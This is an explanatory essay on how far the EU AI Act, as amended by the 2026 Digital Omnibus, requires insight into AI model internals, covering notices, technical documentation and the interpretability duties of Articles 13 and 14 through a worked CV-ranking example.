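# Whether the EU AI Act requires insight into the internals of AI models

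## How the AI Act is arranged and what insight into a model can mean

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until 2028. It bans a short list of practices, sets requirements for AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and places duties on the companies that make large general-purpose models. It also covers companies established outside the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model reaches the EU market when it first becomes available there by any route, including a download, a cloud service or an app that contains the model.

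The opacity of AI systems was one reason for the law. The European Commission's web page *AI Act*, which introduces the rules, says it is "often not possible to find out why" an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether, say, a hiring decision was unfair. Whether the law requires anyone to find out why varies from duty to duty, and depends a good deal on what counts as finding out.

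### Systems and models

The Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. The European Commission explains in its FAQ on the Act that a model is a component, which becomes a system once someone adds parts such as a user interface. A chatbot, for example, is a system that runs on a large language model. Different companies may be responsible for the model and the system, and the law firm CMS points out in *General-purpose AI models* that duties can then arise at both levels.

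An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and an AI system that serves as a safety component of a product under those laws can also be high-risk. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The classification depends on how a system is used, regardless of how sophisticated its technique is, so even a simple statistical model is high-risk if it ranks job applicants.

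The Act's definitions for general-purpose models are based on capability instead. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, describes such a model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Systemic risk is a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Neither definition mentions how a model achieves its capabilities.

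To see what duties each company has, and to whom, suppose that one company trains a large language model, a software firm builds a CV-ranking tool on it, and a retailer uses the tool to choose whom to interview.

- The first company is the provider of a general-purpose model. It must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, in the account that Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives of a Commission statement. If its model is among the most advanced, it must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.
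- The software firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and it carries the heaviest load. It needs a risk management system, logs, rules for its data and arrangements for human oversight. It must register the tool in an EU database and supply instructions for use, and under Article 13 the retailer must be able to interpret the tool's output.
- The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Article 86 gives a rejected applicant a right to an explanation from it.
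- The applicant is an affected person, who owes nothing and may also complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, as Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes.

National bodies called market surveillance authorities supervise most systems. The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, which can examine them under Article 92. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this division. Where one company or corporate group makes both the model and the system, the AI Office now supervises both, with exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and certain systems in policing, finance and the courts. So if the model company in the example sold its own CV-ranking tool, the AI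 Office would supervise it as the tool's maker, while a national authority would still supervise the retailer.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The amending law is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, and took effect on 27 July, six days before the requirements for Annex III systems would have started to apply. The dates below follow the consolidated text of *Article 113* at artificialintelligenceact.eu and the transitional rules for products already on the market.

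| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement against those providers; notices and labels under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by generators that were on the market before August 2026 |
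| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models marketed before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for regulated products |

Providers of general-purpose models therefore had duties for a year before anyone could enforce them. Under Article 113, their chapter of the Act applied early, from August 2025, but Article 101, which contains the fines, did not. The Commission's powers of investigation are in another chapter, which applied from the general date of 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

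The high-risk requirements moved the other way. The original dates were August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for products. Recital 40 of the Digital Omnibus blames late technical standards and late national authorities for the postponement. The Commission had proposed a floating start, to follow its own confirmation that standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and Council dropped the floating part and turned the deadlines into fixed dates. (Machinery goes its own way: the Commission must write matching requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028.)

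The postponement limits what practice can show so far about the meaning of the Act's transparency requirements. In December 2026 the maker of the CV-ranking tool does not yet owe the retailer anything under Article 13, and may never do so for the current version. A high-risk system already on the market on the date the requirements start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Only systems intended for public authorities face a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The postponement covers only three sections of one chapter. Article 86 is outside them and kept its date of August 2026, even though the system classification it relies on does not apply until December 2027.

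### What binds and what only guides

The Act's articles and annexes are law. A good deal of other text accompanies them, and companies will spend more time on that text than on the articles.

Harmonised standards carry the most weight. European standardisation bodies write them at the Commission's request, and companies are free to ignore them. But once the Official Journal has published a standard's reference, a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat it as compliant with the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. This could decide how much insight into a model is needed, because Article 13 requires operation that is "sufficiently transparent" without defining what is sufficient. If a standard accepted a chart of the most influential inputs, a provider with such a chart would be safe in most cases, even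 if the article could be read more strictly.

Codes of practice have less legal effect. The Commission published the code for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A provider may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate to show compliance, but recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus describes the legal effect of such codes as "limited" and states that they give no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's option to approve the code by a formal implementing act. If the code tells its signatories to examine the internals of their models, that is a commitment by the signatories and some evidence of good practice, but it does not bind companies that have not signed.

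Guidelines from the Commission are not binding either, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur states of the guidelines on the definition of an AI system. They are still worth reading, since for general-purpose models their author is also the enforcer. Recitals, the numbered reasons that stand before the articles, do not bind on their own, but courts and authorities read the articles in their light, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* puts it. A recital that speaks of understanding a model cannot create a duty to understand it, though it may settle the reading of an ambiguous article. (The remark that codes have limited legal effect is, as it happens, in a recital.)

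### Why having the weights is not understanding them

Model internals are the values a model uses and produces while computing an output. They include weights, the numbers adjusted during training; activations, the intermediate values computed for a particular input; and gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes.

If a model is small enough, reading its weights is enough to explain its output. For example, a model might rank job applicants by multiplying years of experience by 2 and subtracting 3 for each year out of work. Ana has six years of experience and one year out, so she scores 12 − 3 = 9. Ben has five years of experience and no gap, so he scores 10. Ben ranks first because of Ana's year out, without which she would have scored 12.

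Suppose the firm instead uses a language model with ten billion weights. The software cuts Ana's CV into perhaps a thousand fragments, converts each into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies some simple further operations. The final scores are 0.71 for Ana and 0.74 for Ben. The firm can print every weight, record every activation and, in principle, check all the arithmetic by hand. It would then have a complete and correct account of how the scores were calculated, but nobody could tell from it why Ben scored higher. No weight is labelled "year out of work". Training adjusted the weights jointly to reduce errors, and the same weights contribute to every other applicant's score.

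The usual way round this is a post-hoc explanation, which someone produces afterwards by measuring how the output changes with the input. Suppose Ana's CV contains the line "parental leave, 2023–24". The firm replaces it with another year in her old job, runs the CV again and gets a score of 0.76. It reports that Ana was rejected because of the year out of work. That may be true, but the replacement removed both the gap and the mention of a child, so a model that lowers the score for any gap and one that lowers it for parents would lead to the same report. Discrimination law treats those two models very differently. A test that changed "parental leave" to "travel" would separate them, but someone would have to think of running it.

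Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to identify the computations that cause a model's behaviour. A researcher might search the model's activations for a pattern that appears whenever a CV mentions children, suppress that pattern while leaving Ana's CV unchanged, and see whether her score changes. If it does, the researcher has evidence about the computation itself, not just its inputs and results. The work is laborious, and a finding usually covers only part of the calculation.

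Asking a language model to explain a ranking is no substitute for examining its internals, because the reasons it gives are also output and may not reflect the computation that produced the score. The same is true of its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before an answer.

### Five levels of insight and a test

"Insight into a model" can therefore mean very different things, which fall into five levels.

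1. Notice: people learn that AI is involved, for example from a line on the retailer's application page.
2. Documentation: the company records facts about the model or system and its testing, for example the origin of the training data and the error rates.
3. Explanation of outputs: someone receives reasons for a particular result, for example a letter telling Ana that her year out of work lowered her score.
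4. Access to internals: an examiner can read, and perhaps change, what happens inside the model, for example by recording activations while a set of CVs runs through it.
5. Mechanistic understanding: someone can identify the computation that caused a behaviour, for example by showing that a pattern linked to parenthood, and not the gap, pushed Ana down.

A higher level does not always include the ones below it. An authority with a full copy of the weights (white-box access) may know less about Ana's rejection than she would learn from a decent letter explaining it. Behavioural evaluation, which tests a model only through its inputs and outputs, is not a separate level. It provides material for documentation and explanations.

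A legal duty can be placed on this scale with a compliance test: could a company meet the duty without knowing how its model computes its outputs? A company could comply with the ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 without that knowledge, although the ban's wording seems to concern a model's internals. The ban covers providers of systems intended to generate the forbidden images. It covers other providers only where the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities" or user-facing functions make such images a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and adequate safeguards are missing. The safeguards suggested in recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs. A company can do all of this, and attack its own system to see how often the safeguards fail, without knowing how the model composes a picture.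 Breaching the ban still carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, as with its other prohibitions.

It also matters whether a duty is to know something, to disclose it or to let others look. Article 25, which will apply with the other high-risk requirements, contains the last two. When a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, it takes over the role of provider, and the original provider must normally help it. The original provider has to disclose "known limitations and failure modes", but a firm that never looked for failure modes has little to disclose. It must also give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation", which a firm can do without understanding anything about its own product.

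A duty to know obliges a company to find something out. Providers of high-risk systems will have such a duty for bias, since they must have practices to detect biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. But comparing results between groups of applicants could reveal the bias without showing which computation produces it. Duties to disclose something the company does not yet know are harder cases. If the law entitles Ana to the real reason for her ranking, rather than just a plausible one, someone has to discover that reason before anyone can tell her.

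## Notices to users and technical documentation

### Notices under Article 50

The notices that Article 50 requires disclose that AI is involved but very little about how it works. The European Commission's *Article 50*, which reproduces the article as amended in July 2026, contains five duties, two for providers and three for deployers.

A provider must design any system that deals directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission mentions chatbots, AI agents and avatars in its questions and answers on the article. A line such as "You are chatting with an AI system" would do, as long as it is clear, accessible and on the screen by the first exchange. The provider may leave it out where a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious, and there is an exemption for some police systems. The line would be the same for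 the most advanced language model and for a crude statistical program. Ana would not see one at all, because the CV-ranking tool never deals with her directly. (Article 26 contains a separate duty for the retailer to inform her, but it starts only in December 2027.)

Deployers must label deep fakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. In an evidently artistic or satirical work, the label need only disclose that such content exists, in a way that does not spoil the work. These labels concern the origin of the content, and a newspaper could apply them correctly without knowing which model wrote the text.

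The wording is less clear for emotion recognition and for biometric categorisation, which sorts people by features such as their faces. Deployers must inform the people exposed "of the operation of the system". That could mean telling them how the system operates, which would be closer to an explanation. The European Commission's page about the Article 50 guidelines takes the narrower view that deployers must inform people when they are exposed to such tools. A shop could then give notice with a sign reading "Cameras here estimate customers' emotions" without knowing which facial movements the model reacts to.

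The remaining duty is technical. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect them, using methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Systems that only assist with standard editing, or barely change the user's input, are exempt.

One way to mark text is to adjust the scores that a language model gives to every possible next word. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, differently at each step, and the software slightly raises the scores of one half. In an unmarked passage of 200 words, about 100 will come from the favoured half by chance, give or take about 7. A marked passage might contain 130, and a detector with the key can count them. Engineers need access to the model's final scores to do this, but they don't need to know how the model arrived at them. A company that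 rents a model may lack even that access, so the European Commission mentions marking techniques that model providers could build in for downstream companies in its answers on the general-purpose code.

A voluntary code of practice covers the marking and labelling of generated content. Following it does not conclusively prove compliance, as the law firm Orrick notes in its comparison *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026). If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it may set common rules itself.

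### The technical file for a high-risk system

A technical file takes far more work than a notice. Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must write one before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, the file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities and certification bodies the information they need to check this. Ana has no right to see it, and the retailer receives only the instructions for use. Smaller companies may fill in a simplified form, which the certification bodies must accept.

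The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Much of the list is unrelated to a model's internals: software versions, hardware, the user interface, and photographs of the product if the system is part of one. *AI Cards* (2024), a proposal for machine-readable documentation, notes that the annex describes the majority of its items only at a high level. AESIA (2025), the Spanish supervisory agency for AI, has published a more detailed, non-binding guide to the documentation with worked examples.

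Point 2(b) of the annex comes closest to covering the model itself. It first lists the "general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and then the key design choices, including the reasons and assumptions behind them. AESIA illustrates an assumption with an employee-promotion system that searches written appraisals for positive words such as "efficient" and converts their frequencies into values. A provider can document such an assumption because its own engineers made it.

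For the "main classification choices", AESIA expects a description of the categories into which a system sorts its cases, or the range of values if it produces a number. A conversational tutor does neither, so its provider would record that it trained the system for mathematics and science and that answers about history may be poor. This too requires no knowledge of how the tutor solves an equation.

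The technical documentation must also state what the system "is designed to optimise for". The provider of a machine-learning system should know this exactly, since training needs a numerical target. But a model can reach a target in more than one way. The entry would be the same for two CV-ranking models that agree equally well with recruiters' past choices, even if one recognises relevant experience and the other has picked up the recruiters' dislike of career gaps.

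Point 2(c) covers the system architecture by asking how software components feed into each other, and the language model can be described as a single component. Much of the remaining documentation consists of test results on accuracy, including accuracy for particular groups of people, and on potentially discriminatory impacts, along with dated and signed test logs. All of this is behavioural evaluation. It could expose the model that penalises career gaps if the provider compared applicants with and without them.

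Point 2(e) requires the file to assess the technical measures needed to help deployers interpret outputs. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024) argues that a confidence estimate can serve as such a measure. If the tool gives Ana a score of 0.71 with low confidence, the recruiter knows to read her CV with more care, but still doesn't know how the model produced the score.

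The company that must write the technical documentation may also have little information to put in it. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist for recruitment tools. As the hardest case, they chose a tool that uses somebody else's language model to read CVs and score applicants. The tool's maker is responsible for compliance but depends on the model's maker for technical information. Commercial secrecy is one obstacle to getting that information. An open model removes that obstacle, but Punzi and colleagues find that the algorithm remains inaccessible even then.

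The Digital Omnibus is meant to reduce this secrecy. The amended Article 25(4), which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, requires the supplier and the tool's maker to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply fully. But the supplier can still disclose only what it has found out.

### Documentation of general-purpose models

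Article 53 already requires the model's maker to keep its own documentation. The European Commission's *Article 53* distinguishes documentation for the authorities (contents listed in Annex XI) from documentation for companies that build on the model (contents listed in Annex XII).

*Annex XI*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, lists the model's architecture and number of parameters, its training process, the key design choices, the data, the computing power and the energy consumption. Some of these items describe the model's internals, but the architecture and number of parameters are the same after training as before it, when the weights are random and the model produces gibberish. Whatever the model has learned is in the values of the weights, and the annex has no item for what those values do. Makers of systemic-risk models must also include their evaluation strategies and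 results and, where applicable, describe their adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave).

The documentation can be short. The Model Documentation Form, part of the Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), recommends 20 words for the architecture, 100 for the model's design, 400 for the training process and 200 for the reasons behind the main training decisions. These four entries, the closest to the model's workings, total 720 words. The form recommends another 400 words for the measures against unsuitable data sources.

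The form also specifies who receives which information. The AI Office can request the number of parameters to two significant figures, while downstream companies learn only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. Downstream companies also learn the architecture, but only authorities can request the entry on the training process. This follows the law, since the European Commission's *Annex XII* omits the design choices and the phrase about the relevance of parameters.

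Article 53 entitles downstream companies to a "good understanding" of the model's "capabilities and limitations", though documentation duties rarely mention understanding. According to Recital 101, they need it to build the model into their products and meet their own obligations. Signatories of the Code promise to provide further information for this purpose, normally within 14 days. A table of error rates by language and task would add a good deal to that understanding, and the model's maker could compile it from tests alone.

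Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from writing either file if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, unless the model carries systemic risk. In effect, they provide access to the model's internals instead of documentation. A company that wants to know whether the model handles Portuguese CVs well would learn this more easily from a table of test results than from the weights, though it can run the tests itself.

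The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the documentation requirements.

### The "relevance of the different parameters"

One phrase could require much more than all this. Annex IV requires a high-risk provider to document "the relevance of the different parameters", and Annex XI repeats the words for general-purpose models, adding "as applicable". The Act does not define "parameter", which in machine learning usually means a learned weight. Engineers also use the word loosely for hyperparameters, the settings they choose themselves, such as the number of layers or the size of each training step.

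There is a respectable case that "parameters" here means the weights, because lawyers normally presume that a word keeps its meaning within one law. Annex XI uses "number of parameters" a few lines earlier, where it can only mean learned values. The open-source exemption in Article 53 refers to "parameters, including the weights". Recital 98, which the European Commission quotes in its answers on general-purpose models, mentions models with "at least a billion of parameters", which is too many to be settings chosen by hand.

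The case for the settings starts from the company the phrase keeps. In both annexes it appears among the design specifications, directly after what the system or model "is designed to optimise for", in a list of things that people decided. It also has an ancestor. The European Commission suggested in its white paper on AI of February 2020 that companies keep records of what a model shall optimise for and "which weights are designed to certain parameters at the outset". So somebody sets the weights in advance, as the firm did when it multiplied years of experience by 2. (The parameters in that sentence look like factors such as experience, which is yet another meaning.)

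The Code's form repeats the phrase and gives a sample answer. In it, the model starts from "randomly selected weights", which a standard optimisation method adjusts in two steps: one pass over a large body of text to learn to predict the next word, then ten passes over examples of human preferences. The sample answer does not mention the relevance of any individual weight. So for modern models, the answer to the white paper's question about the initial weights is that they were random.

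AESIA reads the phrase differently again. Its guide calls for all the parameters of the system, with the importance of each for the optimisation goal, but the parameters in its example are input variables. The example is an insulin pump that uses a neural network to predict trends. Its provider explains that it selected blood pressure, pulse and blood sugar as the most significant parameters and rejected blood oxygen because it is hard to measure.

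Suppose that a language model has 400 billion weights.

- If parameters are settings, the provider has perhaps a few dozen to describe. It can take their relevance from its own trials: a smaller training step made a test run more stable, a longer context window helped with long documents. It needs to know that these things happened and can leave open why.
- If parameters are inputs, there is hardly anything to list, because the input is whatever text the user types. The maker of the CV-ranking tool could enter "the CV and the job advertisement". It could also measure which parts of a CV usually move the score, and would then have a post-hoc explanation.
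- If parameters are weights, ten words on each would come to four trillion words.

No person could write four trillion words, but a computer could produce a numerical version. The provider could define a weight's relevance as how much the model's error would rise if the weight were zero. Multiplying the weight by its gradient and reversing the sign gives a rough estimate. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.02 has a relevance of about 0.01. One calculation gives the gradients for all the weights, so the provider could deliver all 400 billion figures, about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, without understanding any of them.

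The figures could also mislead even if the provider measured every effect exactly. Suppose two weights of 3 each receive an input of 1, and the model outputs the larger product, which is 3. Removing either weight alone leaves the output at 3, so each has a relevance of zero, but removing both reduces the output to 0. Large models contain a lot of this redundancy.

Even the strictest meaning of "parameters" would not require mechanistic understanding unless "relevance" meant the role each weight plays in the computation. Nobody has published an account of those roles for a whole model of this size, and it would be odd to read an impossible duty into a brief phrase in an annex. For general-purpose models, "parameters" is better read as the settings, and the Commission and the AI Board of member states have found the Code, with its sample answer, adequate for showing compliance. The meaning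 is less settled for high-risk systems. AESIA's reading of the word as inputs makes good sense for an insulin pump, but a court could choose either inputs or settings.

### A complete file and an unexplained score

Documentation templates tend to describe a model the way engineers do. *TechOps* (2025), a set of templates for the technical documentation the Act requires, organizes its model documentation around uses, architecture, training process, hyperparameters and evaluation metrics. The maker of the CV-ranking tool might fill in the items discussed above as follows.

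| Item in Annex IV | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| General logic | The tool sends each CV and the job advertisement to a language model. The model returns a score between 0 and 1 for suitability, and the tool lists applicants by score. |
| Key design choices | We use a language model because keyword matching missed applicants who described the same skill in other words. The tool deletes names and photographs before scoring. |
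| Classification choices | The tool ranks applicants and rejects nobody. Recruiters see the full list. |
| What the system optimises for | We chose the instructions whose scores agreed best with recruiters' ratings of 5,000 past CVs. |
| Relevance of the parameters | We switched off random variation in the model's answers to keep scores consistent. The tool cuts CVs after 4,000 words, which affects 1 in 200. |
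| Help with interpretation | The tool shows a confidence level beside each score. |

The table has an entry for every item, and every entry could be true, although an authority might want more figures and more thought given to the 5,000 ratings. But nothing in the table helps explain why Ana scored 0.71 and Ben 0.74.

Such entries are also easy to write. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests how well language models judge compliance with the Act, includes a prompt for producing the documents to be judged. A language model receives an extract from the Act and a short description of an AI system, but no system to examine, and has to write a section of the technical documentation with coherent and realistic technical facts.

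An obvious objection is that the entry on general logic describes how text travels between programs but not the logic of the model, which does the ranking. Annex IV requires the general logic of the system "and of the algorithms", so if the provider cannot state the model's logic, the entry is incomplete. Some researchers read the duty this way from the start. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) treats the general-logic item in the Commission's original proposal as a form of explainability for proving compliance. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) calls this and the neighbouring items "clear requirements on the ex-ante explainability" of high-risk AI, meaning that the provider should be able to explain the system before anyone uses it.

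The objection works well against a provider that could say more. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, says that documentation of a linear model should name the attributes with the largest coefficients, after putting all inputs on a common scale. The common scale matters because an attribute with a larger raw coefficient can have less effect on scores. In the firm's old formula, a year out of work had a coefficient of 3 and a year of experience had 2. But if applicants typically differ by five years in experience and only half a year in gaps, experience moves scores by 10 points and gaps by 1.5. A firm that still used the formula and wrote only "a statistical model ranks applicants" would be withholding logic it already knows.

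The objection is weaker against the maker of a language-model tool. The annex requires a description of only the "general" logic, and only as applicable to the system in question. "Algorithms" can refer to the training procedure, which the provider or its supplier can describe. Most importantly, the technical documentation exists to show compliance with requirements such as accuracy and robustness, and providers can show much of this through tests. Awkwardly, a provider with a simple model then has more to disclose about its logic than a provider with an opaque one.

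The Commission could change this without a new law. Under Article 11, it can amend Annex IV in light of technical progress, and Article 53 contains a similar power for Annexes XI and XII. It could add an item on findings about model internals once the methods are good enough. However, it may amend Annex IV only where necessary for assessing compliance, so it would have to name a requirement that authorities cannot check from test results and the rest of the technical documentation.

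## Making the outputs of high-risk systems interpretable

The retailer that uses the CV-ranking tool never sees the technical file. It relies instead on Article 13, which from December 2027 will require the tool's maker to supply instructions for use and to design the tool so that the retailer can make sense of its scores. Article 14 adds that the people who oversee the tool must be able to interpret those scores correctly. Of the rules for high-risk systems, these two come closest to requiring an explanation of how a model reaches its results, but whether they actually require one is disputed.

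### The wording of Article 13

The European Commission's *Article 13* shows no changes from the Digital Omnibus. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The type and degree of transparency must be appropriate for helping the provider and the deployer meet their obligations. The retailer's obligations are mainly in Article 26, which requires it to follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires the retailer to know how the model computes a score.

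Paragraph 2 requires the instructions for use to contain "concise, complete, correct and clear" information that deployers can understand. Being both concise and complete is not easy. But Schnurr (2025) points out in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, an analysis for the think tank CERRE, that the instructions need to contain only part of the technical file, and that summary figures can protect the provider's trade secrets.

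Paragraph 3 lists the minimum contents. Some items apply to every high-risk system, including its purpose, its tested level of accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Performance for particular groups of people belongs in the instructions "when appropriate". The two items that concern explanation apply only "where applicable":

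- Item (b)(iv) covers the system's technical capabilities and characteristics "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output".
- Item (b)(vii) covers information "to enable deployers to interpret the output" and use it appropriately.

In item (iv), "where applicable" most naturally means "if the system has such capabilities", since a provider cannot describe a feature that does not exist. On this reading, a provider that builds no explanation feature has nothing to report under this item. It still has to comply with paragraph 1, so it can omit the feature only if the retailer can interpret the score some other way.

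Item (vii) is odder. Paragraph 1 requires every high-risk system to let deployers interpret its output, but item (vii) requires the information they need for this only "where applicable". Presumably some outputs need no further information. Deployers would need information to interpret a score of 0.71, for example, but not to interpret a safety system stopping a saw because a hand is near the blade.

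Item (d) has no such condition. It requires the instructions to describe the human oversight measures, including "the technical measures put in place to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs", which implies that such measures exist.

Recital 72 explains that these requirements respond to concerns about the opacity and complexity of certain AI systems. It states that deployers should be able "to understand how the AI system works", judge how well it does its job, and know its strengths and weaknesses. It also recommends illustrative examples, which for the CV-ranking tool could be a few pages of sample CVs with their scores and comments on where the tool misjudged them.

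### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. At the retailer, the overseer might be a recruiter with 200 applications and ten interview slots. The provider must enable her, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the tool's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, and disregard or override a score. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output) and to "correctly interpret" the tool's output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available".

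"Available" could refer to the tools in the product or to any tools that exist. The first reading is hard to accept, because a provider could reduce its own duty by including no tools. On the second, the duty grows as research produces new tools, and a method for reading a model's activations would count once firms could use it in practice. But "for example" makes such tools only one consideration. A provider could argue, correctly for most recruiters, that a well-tested confidence level is more helpful than a map of activations.

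A draft European standard on human oversight covers several of these points. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft, has clauses on support for interpreting outputs, training material for overseers and testing for automation bias. According to DIN, the public enquiry on the draft ran until 7 October 2026.

Testing for automation bias is a good idea even when a system provides explanations, because explanations can add to the bias. Schnurr cites experiments in which people were more likely to follow explanations that confirmed what they already believed, and paid less attention to those that contradicted it. The explanations also changed how people decided later cases. A recruiter who dislikes career gaps may feel that her view is confirmed when she reads that a gap lowered Ana's score.

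### One ranking tool, built twice

Suppose the software firm builds two versions of its tool. One turns each CV into 40 features, such as years of relevant experience, months since the last job and number of languages, and feeds them into decision trees. The other is a language model that reads the CV as text. The firm has fine-tuned it, meaning trained it further, on 5,000 past CVs with recruiters' ratings.

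A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. If the tool is one tree with five levels, a recruiter can follow Ana's application by hand. The first question is whether she has at least four years of experience, and the second is whether more than six months have passed since her last job. The answer to both is yes. After three more questions, the recruiter reaches a score and can see which answer would have led to a different one. But a single tree is usually less accurate than many together, so a commercial product might add up small scores from 300 trees with six levels each. Ana's total then depends on 1,800 answers, too many for anyone to keep in mind, even though each question is readable.

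Schnurr describes three grades of interpretability from the research literature. At the lowest, a user can follow the process from input to output, if necessary with mathematical analysis. At the next, every input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. At the highest, a person can run the whole model in their head. The single tree reaches the highest grade, and the 300 trees reach the middle one at best. It is hard for the language model to reach even the lowest.

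Article 13 requires the same of both versions. The recruiter must be able to tell what a score measures, how much the difference between Ana's 0.71 and Ben's 0.74 matters, where the tool tends to go wrong and when to disregard a score. The provider could supply the following (the figures are invented).

| Material | From the decision trees | From the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Score ranges | In tests, when two applicants were 0.03 apart, recruiters preferred the higher-scoring one in 54 of 100 cases. | The same test works. |
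| Error rates by group | Among applicants whom recruiters rated suitable, the tool put 12 percent of those without a career gap in the bottom half, and 27 percent of those with one. | The same test works. |
| Feature contributions | The firm can calculate a contribution for each of the 40 features. | The firm can remove passages from a CV and record how the score changes. The result depends on how it cuts up the text. |
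| Written reasons | A template turns the largest contributions into a sentence. | The model writes the reasons, which may not reflect how it computed the score. |
| Findings from internals | The firm can count how many trees ask about career gaps and see what follows from each answer. | Researchers can look for a pattern linked to, say, parenthood and test its effect. They may not find one. |

Score ranges and error rates probably help the recruiter most, and the firm can produce both without knowing how the model computes its scores. She learns from the score ranges that Ben's lead over Ana is very weak evidence that he is the better candidate, and from the error rates that she should reread low-ranked CVs with career gaps.

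However, these figures measure only agreement with recruiters. Schnurr observes that in hiring it is unclear what would count as the right choice, so there is no true answer against which to measure accuracy. If the recruiters disliked career gaps, the applicants with gaps whom they still rated suitable would be few and unusually strong, and the difference between 12 and 27 percent might vanish.

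Even exact feature contributions can mislead. Suppose the trees together take 0.20 off the score of anyone who has both a gap of more than six months and less than eight years of experience. Ana has both. Shapley values, a common way to divide up such effects, average each feature's effect over every order of adding the features. Compared with an applicant who has neither drawback, the gap takes nothing off Ana's score if it is added first and 0.20 if it is added second, so its contribution is −0.10. Her shorter experience also contributes −0.10. A recruiter who reads the chart will think that Ana would have scored 0.10 more without the gap, but she would have scored 0.20 more, because the deduction applies only to people with both drawbacks. The instructions therefore need to explain what a contribution is.

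The international specification *ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025) also mentions visual, example-based and interactive explanations. An example-based explanation could show the recruiter three past applicants with similar CVs and scores, and let her judge whether the tool has treated them sensibly.

### Usable outputs or explainable models

In an influential early reading of the Act, Panigutti and colleagues, researchers connected with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, argued that it requires outputs deployers can use but not models anyone can explain. Their 2023 paper on the role of explainable AI in the Act concluded that the Act pursues its goals mainly through documentation, transparency about the system and human oversight, and that it does not mandate techniques for explaining individual outputs. Their case study was software that supervises online exams. *From Regulation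 to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) summarises the case as showing that transparency and oversight are possible even when nobody can interpret the decisions directly.

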